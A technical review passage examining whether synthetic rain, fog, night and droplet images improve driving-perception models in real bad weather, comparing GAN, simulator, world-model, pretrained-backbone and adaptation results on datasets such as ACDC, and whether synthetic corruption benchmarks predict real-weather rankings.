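### Racing cars at night and behind wet lenses

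In *Vision in adverse weather*, Teeti, Muşat and colleagues (2022) tested generated images on real night scenes and real droplets. The task was to find the blue and yellow cones that mark the track for a driverless racing car. They trained one CycleGAN on a video of London streets at night and another on their own images with droplets on the lens. They used these networks to turn sunny photographs of the track into 911 night images and 800 droplet images.

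The table shows average precision for five detectors, with boxes counted as correct if they overlap the true box by at least 50%.

| Detector | Real night, sunny training | Real night, with fake night | Real droplets, sunny training | Real droplets, with fake night | Real droplets, with fake droplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Scaled YOLOv4 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
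| YOLOv5s | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| EfficientDet | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Training on fake night images improved every detector at night, by an average of 33 points out of 100. For YOLOv5s, it closed 70% of the gap in performance between night and sunshine, far more than the filters and repainted images did in the earlier detection studies. New scenery can't explain the gain, because the fake images show the same track as the sunny ones.

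Surprisingly, fake night images helped detectors more on real droplets than fake droplets did. The night images improved all five detectors, by almost five points on average, while fake droplets helped three and harmed two, with almost no average effect. Teeti and colleagues suggest that the night images helped by making the training set more varied. Their fake droplets were also less realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance of 138 from the images used to train the generator, compared with 84 for fake night. Droplets are probably harder to imitate because they distort and hide parts of the scene, whereas night mainly changes light and colour.

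The study's headline gains, 42.7 points at night and 4.4 with droplets, come from combining both kinds of fake image. These figures exclude EfficientDet, which gained one point at night and lost six with droplets. The researchers did not test a simple darkening filter, so the results don't show that a neural network was necessary. The task, finding two colours of cone on a racetrack, is also much easier than finding pedestrians in city traffic.

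### Edited photographs in a simulator and on real roads

Gurbindo and colleagues used the same editing method in two experiments, one in the CARLA simulator and one with real photographs. In the experiment with photographs, they trained detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, then replaced about half of those images with edited ones. They tested the detectors on ACDC for bad weather and on BDD100K for clear weather. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, again with a 50% overlap requirement.

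| Condition | Simulator, clear training | Simulator, with edited images | Real photographs, clear training | Real photographs, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.635 | 0.728 |
| Fog | 0.635 | 0.781 | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| Night | 0.556 | 0.717 | 0.345 | 0.413 |
| Rain | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.348 | 0.375 |
| Snow | – | – | 0.413 | 0.435 |

In fog, the edited images recovered 59% of the lost performance in the simulator but only 10% on real photographs. At night, the shares were 50% and 23%.

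Even the real gains may have little to do with weather. The detector improved more in clear conditions (by 0.093) than in any kind of bad weather, although it trained on fewer clear photographs than before. Two versions of YOLOv10 showed no clear benefit on real photographs, and most of their scores fell slightly. Gurbindo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they write in their abstract that the experiments demonstrate the method's effectiveness in real environments.

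### World models tested in real rain and fog

Ren and colleagues provide stronger evidence from ordinary roads. They trained a lane detector and a 3D object detector on 2,000 real driving clips, with and without an equal number of generated clips added to each epoch. They tested the lane detector on 2,800 other real clips in varied weather. For lanes, they also tried Albumentations, a software library of simple filters for rain, fog and night.

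Lane scores in the table are F1. Object scores are a version of AP that is lenient about errors in distance.

| Real test clips | Lanes, real clips only | Lanes, with filters | Lanes, with generated video | Objects, real clips only | Objects, with generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 | 0.299 | 0.337 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.323 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.308 |
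| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 | 0.285 | 0.321 |

Generated video raised the lane detection score by 0.048 in both rain and fog, and simple filters raised it by slightly more than half as much. Much of the improvement from generated video was general, since the score over all clips rose by 0.034. For objects, the gains in rain and fog (0.043) were only a little larger than the overall gain of 0.038. These general gains make sense because the generated clips include sunny scenes and show new buildings and vehicles as well as new weather.

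The benefit for lanes shrank as the amount of real footage grew. In fog, it fell from 9.4% of the original score with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. When the object detector used six cameras instead of one, adding as many generated clips as real ones lowered its score in fog from 0.320 to 0.317. Adding half as many raised it to 0.328.

Longer training may also explain such gains. According to *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), researchers often train first on generated data and then on real data, which doubles the number of epochs. When networks trained only on real data were given the same number of epochs, the advantage of generated data became negligible. The paper proposes a different generator, which inserts new objects into real scenes, and reports gains from adding less than 2% synthetic samples.

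*DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) also gets better results with less generated video by choosing scenes and objects that the current detector handles badly. In its first round, it used about one synthetic frame for every six real ones and did better than a method that used nearly equal numbers of each. Its main comparison covers the whole nuScenes validation set, so it does not show how much the detector improved in rain.

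Ren and colleagues added an equal number of generated clips, which probably doubled the amount of training per epoch. The comparison with filters largely avoids this problem, because they mixed in filtered clips at the same ratio. Generated video still outperformed filtered clips by 0.023 in rain and 0.021 in fog. The researchers report no such comparison for object detection.

The world model also had an advantage over the filters because Ren and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 hours of real driving. This footage was recorded on NVIDIA's own driving platform and selected partly to cover different weather. The generated clips therefore reflect some of what the world model learned from real rain and fog, whereas the lane detector trained only on real clips learned from just 2,000 of them.

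## How synthetic weather compares with real bad-weather images and large pretrained models

Most of the studies so far compared retraining on synthetic weather with not retraining. Engineers have other options, such as labelling real bad-weather images or starting from a network already trained on a very large collection of photographs. Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch compared several of these options by retraining copies of a large pretrained network on clear images, filtered images, generated weather or real bad weather. They then tested every copy on the same real images from ACDC. That dataset has 5,509 labelled images, of which 1,503 show normal conditions and the rest show fog, night, rain or snow (*ACDC*, 2021).

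### The Bosch pipeline

The pipeline combines a simulator, a diffusion model and a GAN:

1. The CARLA simulator records a drive in clear weather, then replays the same movements of cars and pedestrians in fog, rain or darkness. This gives matching pairs of images.
2. A diffusion model, ALDM, makes a more photographic picture from the simulator's map of pixel classes. It can also produce snow, which CARLA lacks.
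3. Software blends the two pictures, because diffusion models often garble small objects.
4. A GAN called DAUNIT learns from the pairs how to turn a clear image into a bad-weather one. About 10% of its clear training images are real photographs.
5. The GAN adds weather to real clear photographs from ACDC, which keep their labels.

The blend in step 3 is

$$I_B = w\,I_D + (1-w)\,I_S,$$

where $I_D$ is the diffusion picture, $I_S$ is the simulator picture and $w$ depends on the class of the pixel. It is 0.9 for sky and buildings but only 0.1 for cars and traffic lights, so the objects that matter most come almost entirely from the simulator.

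The researchers describe the method as free of real bad-weather data. They did use 20 unlabelled frames per condition, but only to match colours.

Their filters were more specialized than the common corruptions. The rain filter removed colour, darkened and blurred the image, and drew slanted streaks and windscreen drops. The night filter darkened the image, especially the sky, and shifted the image's colours away from blue. The fog filter scattered 2,000 semi-transparent blobs over the image without accounting for how far away objects were.

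### Segmentation with filters, generated weather and real weather

For segmentation, Shapiro and colleagues used Rein, a method built on a large pretrained network. They trained it on Cityscapes and then on clear ACDC images, which they also included in every other training set. The table shows mIoU on ACDC's validation images.

| Images added to the clear ones | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
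|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Filtered | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Filtered and generated | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Real images helped most in all four bad conditions. A useful way to judge the synthetic ones is the share of that improvement they deliver:

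$$\text{share of real-data gain} = \frac{S_{\text{synthetic}} - S_{\text{clear only}}}{S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{clear only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the score after each kind of training. The shares below use the unrounded scores.

| Test images | Gain from real images | Share from filters | Share from filters and generated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.1 points | none | none |
| Rain | 3.7 points | 23% | 9% |
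| Night | 4.3 points | 65% | 62% |
| Snow | 5.6 points | 15% | 16% |
| Average of the four | 3.9 points | 28% | 24% |
| All, including clear | 3.2 points | 24% | 44% |

Generated weather appears almost twice as good as filters in the last row because of clear images, where the score rose by 3.2 points. In bad weather, the two averages are 75.2 and 75.3. Shapiro and colleagues report a gain of only 0.4 points on bad-weather images alone, from 75.1 to 75.5.

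The "filtered and generated" row also doesn't test the full pipeline, because the researchers combined the filtered images with the output of two shortened versions, one without the diffusion model and one without the GAN. Adding these generated images to the filtered ones seems to have brought no further benefit in bad weather. The researchers suggest that the improvement in clear weather comes from the large number of synthetic images, about five for every real bad-weather image.

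They repeated each experiment ten times and compared the results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs. Their threshold was p < 0.1, so if two methods were equally good, the results would still pass as different about one time in ten, twice as often as with the usual threshold of 0.05. They don't report how much the scores varied between runs. The half-point difference between the two synthetic sets in rain is therefore too small to say which is better.

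Synthetic images did much better at night than in snow, perhaps because snow covers the road and kerb with something that wasn't in the original photograph. The fog result is harder to explain. The network already scored higher in fog than in clear weather, but it still had room to improve, since real images added two points.

Some of the benefit of real bad-weather images could come from the extra streets and traffic in them. That part is probably small, because these images raised the clear-weather score by only 0.25 points.

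### Object detection, and the odd case of fog

Shapiro and colleagues also trained EVA-02, an object detector already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They averaged the results of five runs for each training set. They give no score for a detector trained only on clear ACDC images, so we cannot calculate how much of the gain from real bad-weather images synthetic weather achieves.

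| Images added to the clear ones | AP, bad weather | AP, all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Generated, without the diffusion model | 33.9 | 33.0 |
| Generated, full pipeline with ALDM | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| Real bad weather | 39.1 | 36.4 |

In bad weather, training on the best generated images scored 0.6 points higher than using the filters and 5.2 points lower than training on real images. The diffusion model, ALDM, made the pictures less useful for training, although it was meant to make them more realistic. Training directly on simulator images, without the GAN, gave an AP of 29.9 over all conditions, and adding ALDM's pictures lowered it to 20.6.

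They then added one kind of weather at a time. For rain, night and snow, the most useful real training images were those from the same condition, as one would expect. Fog was different:

| Weather added to the clear images | AP in real fog, real training images | AP in real fog, GAN training images |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 46.5 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Night | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Snow | 51.4 | – |

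Real fog images were the least useful of the four for detecting objects in fog, and even generated night images worked better. Shapiro and colleagues do not explain this, but by their count the foggy images contain far fewer difficult objects than the clear and night ones, so a detector may learn less about traffic from them. If so, the objects in a training image can matter more than its weather.

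Another possibility is that fog, rain and snow affect a network in similar ways. *LiDSeg* (2026), a paper on efficient segmentation, reports that training on any of these three conditions transfers well to the other two. A single network trained on all of ACDC's conditions also consistently beat networks that specialized in one.

### Why large pretrained networks leave less to add

A segmentation network has a backbone, which turns the image into numerical features, and a smaller head, which uses them to assign a class to each pixel. In older driving models, the backbone was typically trained on about a million labelled ImageNet photographs. DINOv2, a widely used newer backbone, was trained on 142 million unlabelled photographs. These almost certainly include streets in rain, fog and darkness, so the backbone may already produce features that remain useful in bad weather before it is trained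 on any driving data.

The difficulty is keeping those features. If engineers retrain the whole network on a few thousand clear street scenes, it can lose some of what it learned earlier. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, introduced Rein to prevent this. They froze the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged, and trained small modules called adapters between its layers:

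$$f_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(f_i + \Delta f_i)$$

$L_{i+1}$ is a frozen layer, $f_i$ is the set of features from the layer before it, and $\Delta f_i$ is the adapter's correction. To calculate the correction, the adapter compares each patch of the image with 100 learned vectors, called tokens:

$$S_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_i T_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

Here $T_i$ holds the tokens, $c$ is the number of features per patch, and $S_i$ measures how closely each patch matches each token. The adapter then combines the matching tokens' adjustments. One token has no adjustment, which helps the adapter avoid changing features that are already good. The adapters have about 3 million trainable weights, compared with 304 million in the backbone.

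Wei and colleagues trained Rein on clear Cityscapes images and tested it on ACDC. They compared it with HGFormer, an earlier method also trained without bad-weather driving images.

| ACDC test images | HGFormer | Rein with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.9 | 76.4 |
| Rain | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| Snow | 68.6 | 79.5 |
| Night | 52.7 | 70.6 |
| All | 67.2 | 77.6 |

The 10.4-point gain is much larger than the gain from synthetic weather in the Bosch study, which started from Rein. In that study, filters raised the bad-weather average by 1.1 points, and real labelled images raised it by 3.9. The two studies used different ACDC images, so these gains are only roughly comparable.

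*Rein++* (2025), a follow-up paper, tests more directly whether augmentation still helps. It tries two augmentation methods. AdvStyle changes image styles to make them harder for the network, and PASTA varies the strength of an image's frequency components. All the networks below use a DINOv2 backbone and were trained on Cityscapes, and the scores are mIoU on ACDC's validation images.

| Training | No special augmentation | AdvStyle | PASTA |
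|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 68.9 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| Backbone frozen | 71.5 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

Augmentation added about two points when the whole network was retrained, but almost nothing when the backbone was frozen. Freezing alone helped more than either augmentation method. This suggests that augmentation had mostly been offsetting damage from retraining the backbone, which freezing largely prevents.

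Wei and colleagues found much the same when they trained on scenes from a video game and tested on real streets. They tried three augmentation methods with two backbones, each either frozen or fully retrained. Of the 12 combinations, two raised the average score, by at most 0.3 points, and nine lowered it.

Some pretrained models, however, do better when fully retrained than when frozen. In the *Rein++* experiments, CLIP scored 56.0 on ACDC with a frozen backbone and 63.2 after full retraining, and EVA-02 scored 59.1 and 69.4. Larger models don't always score higher either. InternVL-C, with 6 billion weights, reached 68.1 with adapters, while the much smaller DINOv2-Large reached 71.9.

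Pretraining also doesn't protect against every kind of distortion. On Cityscapes images with the strongest Gaussian noise, Rein scored 6.2 and HGFormer scored 27.2. This is probably because the web has many photographs of fog but few with such extreme noise.

The Bosch results at night show that augmentation can still help a large pretrained network in conditions where the network remains weak. Smaller networks may need augmentation more. They matter because a backbone with 300 million weights takes a lot of computing power to run in a car.

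### ACDC scores from early adaptation methods to 2026

Many researchers use ACDC to test a related approach, in which a network trains on labelled clear-weather images and unlabelled bad-weather ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, list the scores of earlier methods of this kind, from AdaptSegNet to MIC. The table shows some of these scores alongside results for large pretrained backbones. All scores are mIoU on ACDC's test images.

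| Method | Year | Bad-weather ACDC images in training | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptSegNet | 2018 | unlabelled | 33.4 |
| DAFormer | 2022 | unlabelled | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 2022 | unlabelled | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | unlabelled | 70.4 |
| Rein, DINOv2-Large | 2023 | none | 77.6 |
| SoMA, DINOv2-Large | 2024 | apparently none | 78.8 |
| Shapiro and colleagues, Rein | 2025 | 20 per condition, for colour only | 78.6 |
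| *Rein++*, DINOv2-Giant | 2025 | unlabelled | 78.4 |
| HeuSCM, HRDA | 2026 | unlabelled | 72.9 |
| ICM, DINOv3 | 2026 | unlabelled | 75.7 |

Scores rose quickly until about 2023, and the best have since stayed between 77 and 79. The highest overall is SoMA's 78.8, from 2024, and the highest 2026 score in the table is ICM's 75.7. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026), which introduced HeuSCM, and Li and colleagues both describe their results as state of the art, but neither includes Rein++ or SoMA in its ACDC comparison.

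SoMA, like Rein, trains a small part of a large pretrained network. Shapiro and colleagues cite its ACDC score and list it among methods that use unlabelled ACDC images, but *SoMA* (2024) presents it as a method for domain generalization, which means handling conditions absent from training.

Shapiro and colleagues scored about one point higher than Rein, but they also trained on labelled clear images from ACDC. They give no test score for a network trained on those clear images alone, so it is unclear how much of the extra point came from synthetic weather.

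These figures are not comparable with scores on ACDC's validation images, which seem to be harder. Rein scored 77.6 on the test images and 71.1 on the validation images.

### Learning from bad weather without labels

Recording a rainy drive is much cheaper than labelling every pixel of it, so unlabelled images are an obvious compromise between synthetic weather and labelled real images. Most current methods use two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts the classes in an unlabelled image, and the student learns from these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as well as from the labelled clear images. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

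$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.999 in their experiments, so the teacher changes slowly and its predictions are steadier than the student's. The student usually gets a harder version of the image, such as one with patches hidden, so that it has to use the surrounding scene.

This approach helps less when the starting network is already good. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) measured the benefit with a DINOv2 backbone and unlabelled Cityscapes images in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*

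| Labelled training images | mIoU without unlabelled images | mIoU with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video-game dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| BDD100K | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Cityscapes shows clear weather, so these results are better evidence about unfamiliar streets than about fog or snow. However, the ACDC results are similar. With DINOv2-Large, *Rein++* scored 77.7 on the test images after learning from unlabelled ACDC images, compared with 77.6 for Rein without them. The *Rein++* paper also gives a validation score of 76.9 with unlabelled images, five points above its score without them. That would be a much larger benefit, but the paper gives the same 76.9 for a different task, so one of the two may be a mistake.

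When the teacher assigns a wrong pseudo-label with high confidence, the student learns the mistake. Li and colleagues found that even with a DINOv3 backbone, the MIC method confused sky with road in fog and snow. Their method, ICM, copies patches that the teacher labels with high confidence over uncertain patches of the same class, and trains the student to make the same predictions as before. This raised mIoU by 1.3 to 2.0 points with DINOv3, but ICM's IoU for sky was still only 77.4, compared with 95.6 for WA2Net, an older method with a lower overall score. Li and colleagues also suspect that ICM is less effective on very dark nights, when sky and trees are hard to tell apart.

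### Adapting during the drive

A network can also keep adjusting its weights while in use, which would let it respond to weather that its developers never recorded. It must do this without labels, processing images in the order they arrive. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced a standard test of this. A network trained on Cityscapes receives 400 unlabelled ACDC images for each of four conditions, in the order fog, night, rain and snow. Later studies usually repeat the sequence ten times.

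The paper's own method, CoTTA, uses a teacher model and a student model and occasionally resets some weights to their original values. CoTTA raised average mIoU over ten rounds from 56.7 to 59.3, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). A newer method in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reached 62.9 by setting separate confidence thresholds for each image and class.

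TENT, a simpler method, shows how this can go wrong. It adjusts the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Low entropy means high confidence, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Test-Time Training for Semantic Segmentation with Output Contrastive Loss* (2023) reports TENT's scores for each round:

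| Condition | No adaptation | TENT, round 1 | TENT, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.1 | 69.0 | 61.8 |
| Night | 40.3 | 40.2 | 29.8 |
| Rain | 59.7 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Snow | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.8 |

TENT barely changed the scores at first, but by the tenth round the network scored 7 to 11 points lower than it did without TENT. The 2026 survey attributes this to SegFormer, the network in these tests, using a type of normalisation that does not suit TENT. That may explain why TENT didn't help, but the steady decline looks more like errors building up as the network grows more confident in its mistakes.

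The type of normalisation could also explain why recalculating normalisation averages helped Saikia and colleagues' classifiers on bad-weather pictures but lowered SegFormer's average score here from 56.7 to 55.3. The best of these adapted networks scored 62.9, compared with 71.5 for a frozen DINOv2 backbone on ACDC's validation images without adaptation.

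## Does a score on synthetic corruptions predict performance in real weather?

Papers on synthetic corruptions often merge two claims. The ranking claim is that a model that beats another on artificially corrupted images will also beat it in real weather. The training claim is that retraining a model on such images improves its performance in real weather. Either claim can be true without the other. Most experiments so far concern the training claim, but the ranking claim matters to engineers who have no bad-weather recordings and choose between models by their synthetic scores.

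### Accuracy beyond what clean images predict

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including the common corruptions. Others used unaltered photographs that differ from ImageNet's in some natural way, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

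A classifier that does well on clean photographs usually does well on unfamiliar ones too, so a high score under new conditions may only mean that the model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line to 78 ordinary models to predict each model's accuracy under the new conditions from its accuracy on clean images. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above or below that line:

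$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy under the new conditions, and $\beta$ is the prediction from the line.

Suppose model A scores 80% on clean images and 75% under new conditions, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that ordinary models with those clean scores typically reach 70% and 80%, respectively, under the new conditions. Model A then has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = +5 points, and model B has 76 − 80 = −4, although B is more accurate in both cases. A training method that turned B into A would raise effective robustness by nine points but lower accuracy under the new conditions by one point. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$, and consider a method useful only if both numbers are positive.

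Subtracting the clear-weather gain, as in the simulated highway experiment, was a cruder version of the same idea.

Among models with special training or design, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and in varied settings. The correlations were higher for two sets of still frames from videos, at 0.61 and 0.52. Taori and colleagues don't explain the difference, but video frames often contain compression artefacts and motion blur, which the synthetic corruptions imitate.

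Their results also show that a synthetic corruption can help predict performance on real images without being useful for training. Scores on images with altered brightness or Gaussian blur predicted performance on the new photographs better than many other synthetic scores did, but training a network on either corruption gave it no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. In one of the video sets, by contrast, training on JPEG compression raised accuracy by 6.3 points and Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0, but these gains did not appear consistently in the other natural tests.

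Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic image changes often brings little or no robustness to natural ones. But none of their main natural tests isolates weather, so the conclusion applies to fog and snow only by analogy.

### Real blur and French shopfronts

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disputed that conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Hendrycks had helped create the common corruptions. The paper's most direct test uses 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows error rates, taken from the paper's supplement, for a ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Each synthetic figure is an average over four blur filters.

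| Training | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Repainting in artistic styles | 61% | 56.7% |
| Pretraining on about ten times more labelled images | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The order is almost the same in both columns. Each row starts from the same network design, so this is better evidence about training than a comparison of unrelated models. The network with the best result, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, made slightly more errors on clean photographs than the ordinary one (24.2% compared with 23.9%), so general accuracy doesn't explain its result.

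The synthetic scores predicted the sizes of the gains poorly. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. Extra pretraining reduced it by about 6 points on synthetic blur and 4 on real blur. An engineer who looked only at the synthetic results would choose the better method but expect nearly three times the real improvement, and would underrate pretraining relative to augmentation.

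Hendrycks and colleagues also tested photographs of shopfronts from Google Street View. They trained classifiers to recognize 20 types of business from images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, then tested them on images from a different year, camera or country. Changing the year or using an older camera had little effect. On images from France, the ordinary network's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, which image filters don't imitate.

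Both papers can therefore be right about the tests they ran. Synthetic corruptions are informative when the real change affects sharpness, texture or other local features of the image, but much less so when the scene itself is different. The papers also agree where they overlap, on a collection of paintings, toys and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on this collection from 63.9% to 53.2%, and Taori and colleagues calculated a large effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination.

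Weather belongs to both categories, because thin fog mostly lowers contrast, while snow also covers the road markings and changes what people wear and how they drive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat their blur result as support for the common corruptions in general, but only four of the 15 are blurs, and the paper has no matching test in real fog, snow or darkness.

### Segmentation models on ACDC

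Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on clear Cityscapes photographs and tested each one on both Cityscapes images with the common corruptions at severity 3 and real-weather images from ACDC. The last column of the table gives the squared correlation between the two scores, which is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit to the synthetic scores accounts for.

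| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.76 | 58% |
| Snow filter | Snow | 0.87 | 75% |
| Frost filter | Fog | 0.68 | 46% |
| Fog filter | Fog | 0.35 | 12% |
| Brightness filter | Night | 0.27 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues infer from the first row that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions. The other rows don't support so broad a statement. A model's score on the fog filter is a poor predictor of its rank in real fog, and the brightness filter, which adds light, is nearly useless for predicting performance at night. None of the 15 filters simulates rain, so the paper has no like-for-like comparison for it. Even the average leaves about two fifths of the variation unexplained. The paper's conclusion is more careful and identifies fog and brightness as weak points.

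Oddly, scores with the frost filter, which pastes a picture of ice crystals over the street, predicted performance in real fog better than scores with the fog filter did. This could be chance, because the 95% ranges for the two filters overlap. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and backbone for Cityscapes, and if each counted once, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0 to 0.65 for fog and 0.40 to 0.85 for frost.

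It could also be a sign that the correlations partly reflect general model quality. The models range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), and a newer network may do better on frost, on snow and in real fog because it is better overall. Agnihotri and colleagues do not subtract what each model's score on clean images would predict, so they can't separate this effect from robustness to weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark with 76 segmentation models, repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real conditions. It also reports that models with transformer backbones, the newer of two main families, are much more robust to corruptions than models with convolutional ones. Mixing the two families in one comparison could produce a high correlation even if synthetic scores were no help in choosing between two transformers.

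None of this directly tests whether retraining on corrupted images helps in real weather. Every model in the ACDC comparison learned from clear images, and the models differ mainly in design, so the correlation describes the effect of switching from one network to another. Retraining a single network can raise its synthetic score just by teaching it to handle the filter. To find out whether the correlation also holds for retraining, researchers would need to retrain one segmentation model in many ways and check whether the versions that improve most on filtered images also improve most on ACDC, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with blur.

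### Rivals that change places

Even when scores on artificial and real conditions correlate highly across many models, the artificial scores can rank two particular models in the wrong order. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about driving videos, some with artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness and others recorded in the real conditions. Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) scored 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points higher than Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) in all four artificial conditions, but 5.2 to 7.4 points lower in all four real ones.

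The models' overall order held up fairly well, despite the reversals that He and colleagues stress. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.87 between the models' averages on artificial driving conditions and their scores on the real videos. The overall order is easy to predict because the models range from under one billion weights to 125 billion, and large ones usually beat small ones in both tests. Engineers more often have to choose between two models of similar size, such as Gemma and Cosmos, and for that pair the synthetic test favored the model that did worse on the real videos. The artificial and real videos also show different scenes and come with different questions, so weather may not be the only cause of the reversals.

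The type of synthetic test can matter as much as whether the test is synthetic or real. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared programs that work out a camera's path from its video, which a car can use to track its position. With simple image filters, DPVO had a smaller error than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that mostly take account of depth or scene structure, DROID-SLAM did better in all 33.

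The researchers then used one real drive for each of three conditions. The table shows how much smaller DROID-SLAM's error was than DPVO's, so a negative number means DPVO had the smaller error. The synthetic effects here combine a contrast change with rain, fog or brightness.

| Synthetic effect | Real drive | Synthetic advantage | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | Rainy afternoon | 18.0 m | 16.4 m |
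| Fog and contrast | Cloudy winter morning | 2.3 m | 5.2 m |
| Brightness and contrast | Cloudy evening | 5.5 m | −10.9 m |

The synthetic test picked the right program in two cases out of three. Tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time, and a cloudy winter morning is not the same as fog. DPVO did better in the real evening conditions. It also did better at every strength when only brightness or only contrast was changed, but the other program did better when both were changed together, so a more elaborate filter evidently isn't always a better predictor.

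Two of the three researchers also worked on the ACDC comparison. Here they describe synthetic corruptions as useful for diagnosing weaknesses, but not as a way to predict error on the road.

### When the test's corruptions enter the training set

Even a synthetic test that ranks ordinary models well can stop predicting performance in real weather once engineers train models on its corruptions. Similarly, a 50-word vocabulary test gives a fair idea of how many words a student knows only if the student hasn't seen the list in advance. This is why Michaelis and colleagues reserve the 15 corruptions for testing.

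He and colleagues' experiments show how far synthetic and real scores can diverge. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on roughly 31,000 questions about artificially degraded videos, varying the number of epochs and the learning rate. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 76.7% of the questions about real driving in bad weather and at night. The synthetic test videos were new to the model but had the same types of degradation as the training videos.

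| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on synthetic videos | Accuracy on real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Half an epoch, high learning rate | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| Two epochs, high learning rate | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Two epochs, low learning rate | 87.3% | 81.8% |

The last two versions score almost the same on synthetic videos but differ by almost seven points on real ones. The version with the best synthetic score does the worst of the three on real videos, and worse than the model before fine-tuning.

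In the main experiment, with one epoch and a learning rate between these two, accuracy on the real videos rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. It improved in all four conditions, by 5.5 points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog. The same artificial videos were therefore useful for training, even though scores on them ranked some models wrongly.

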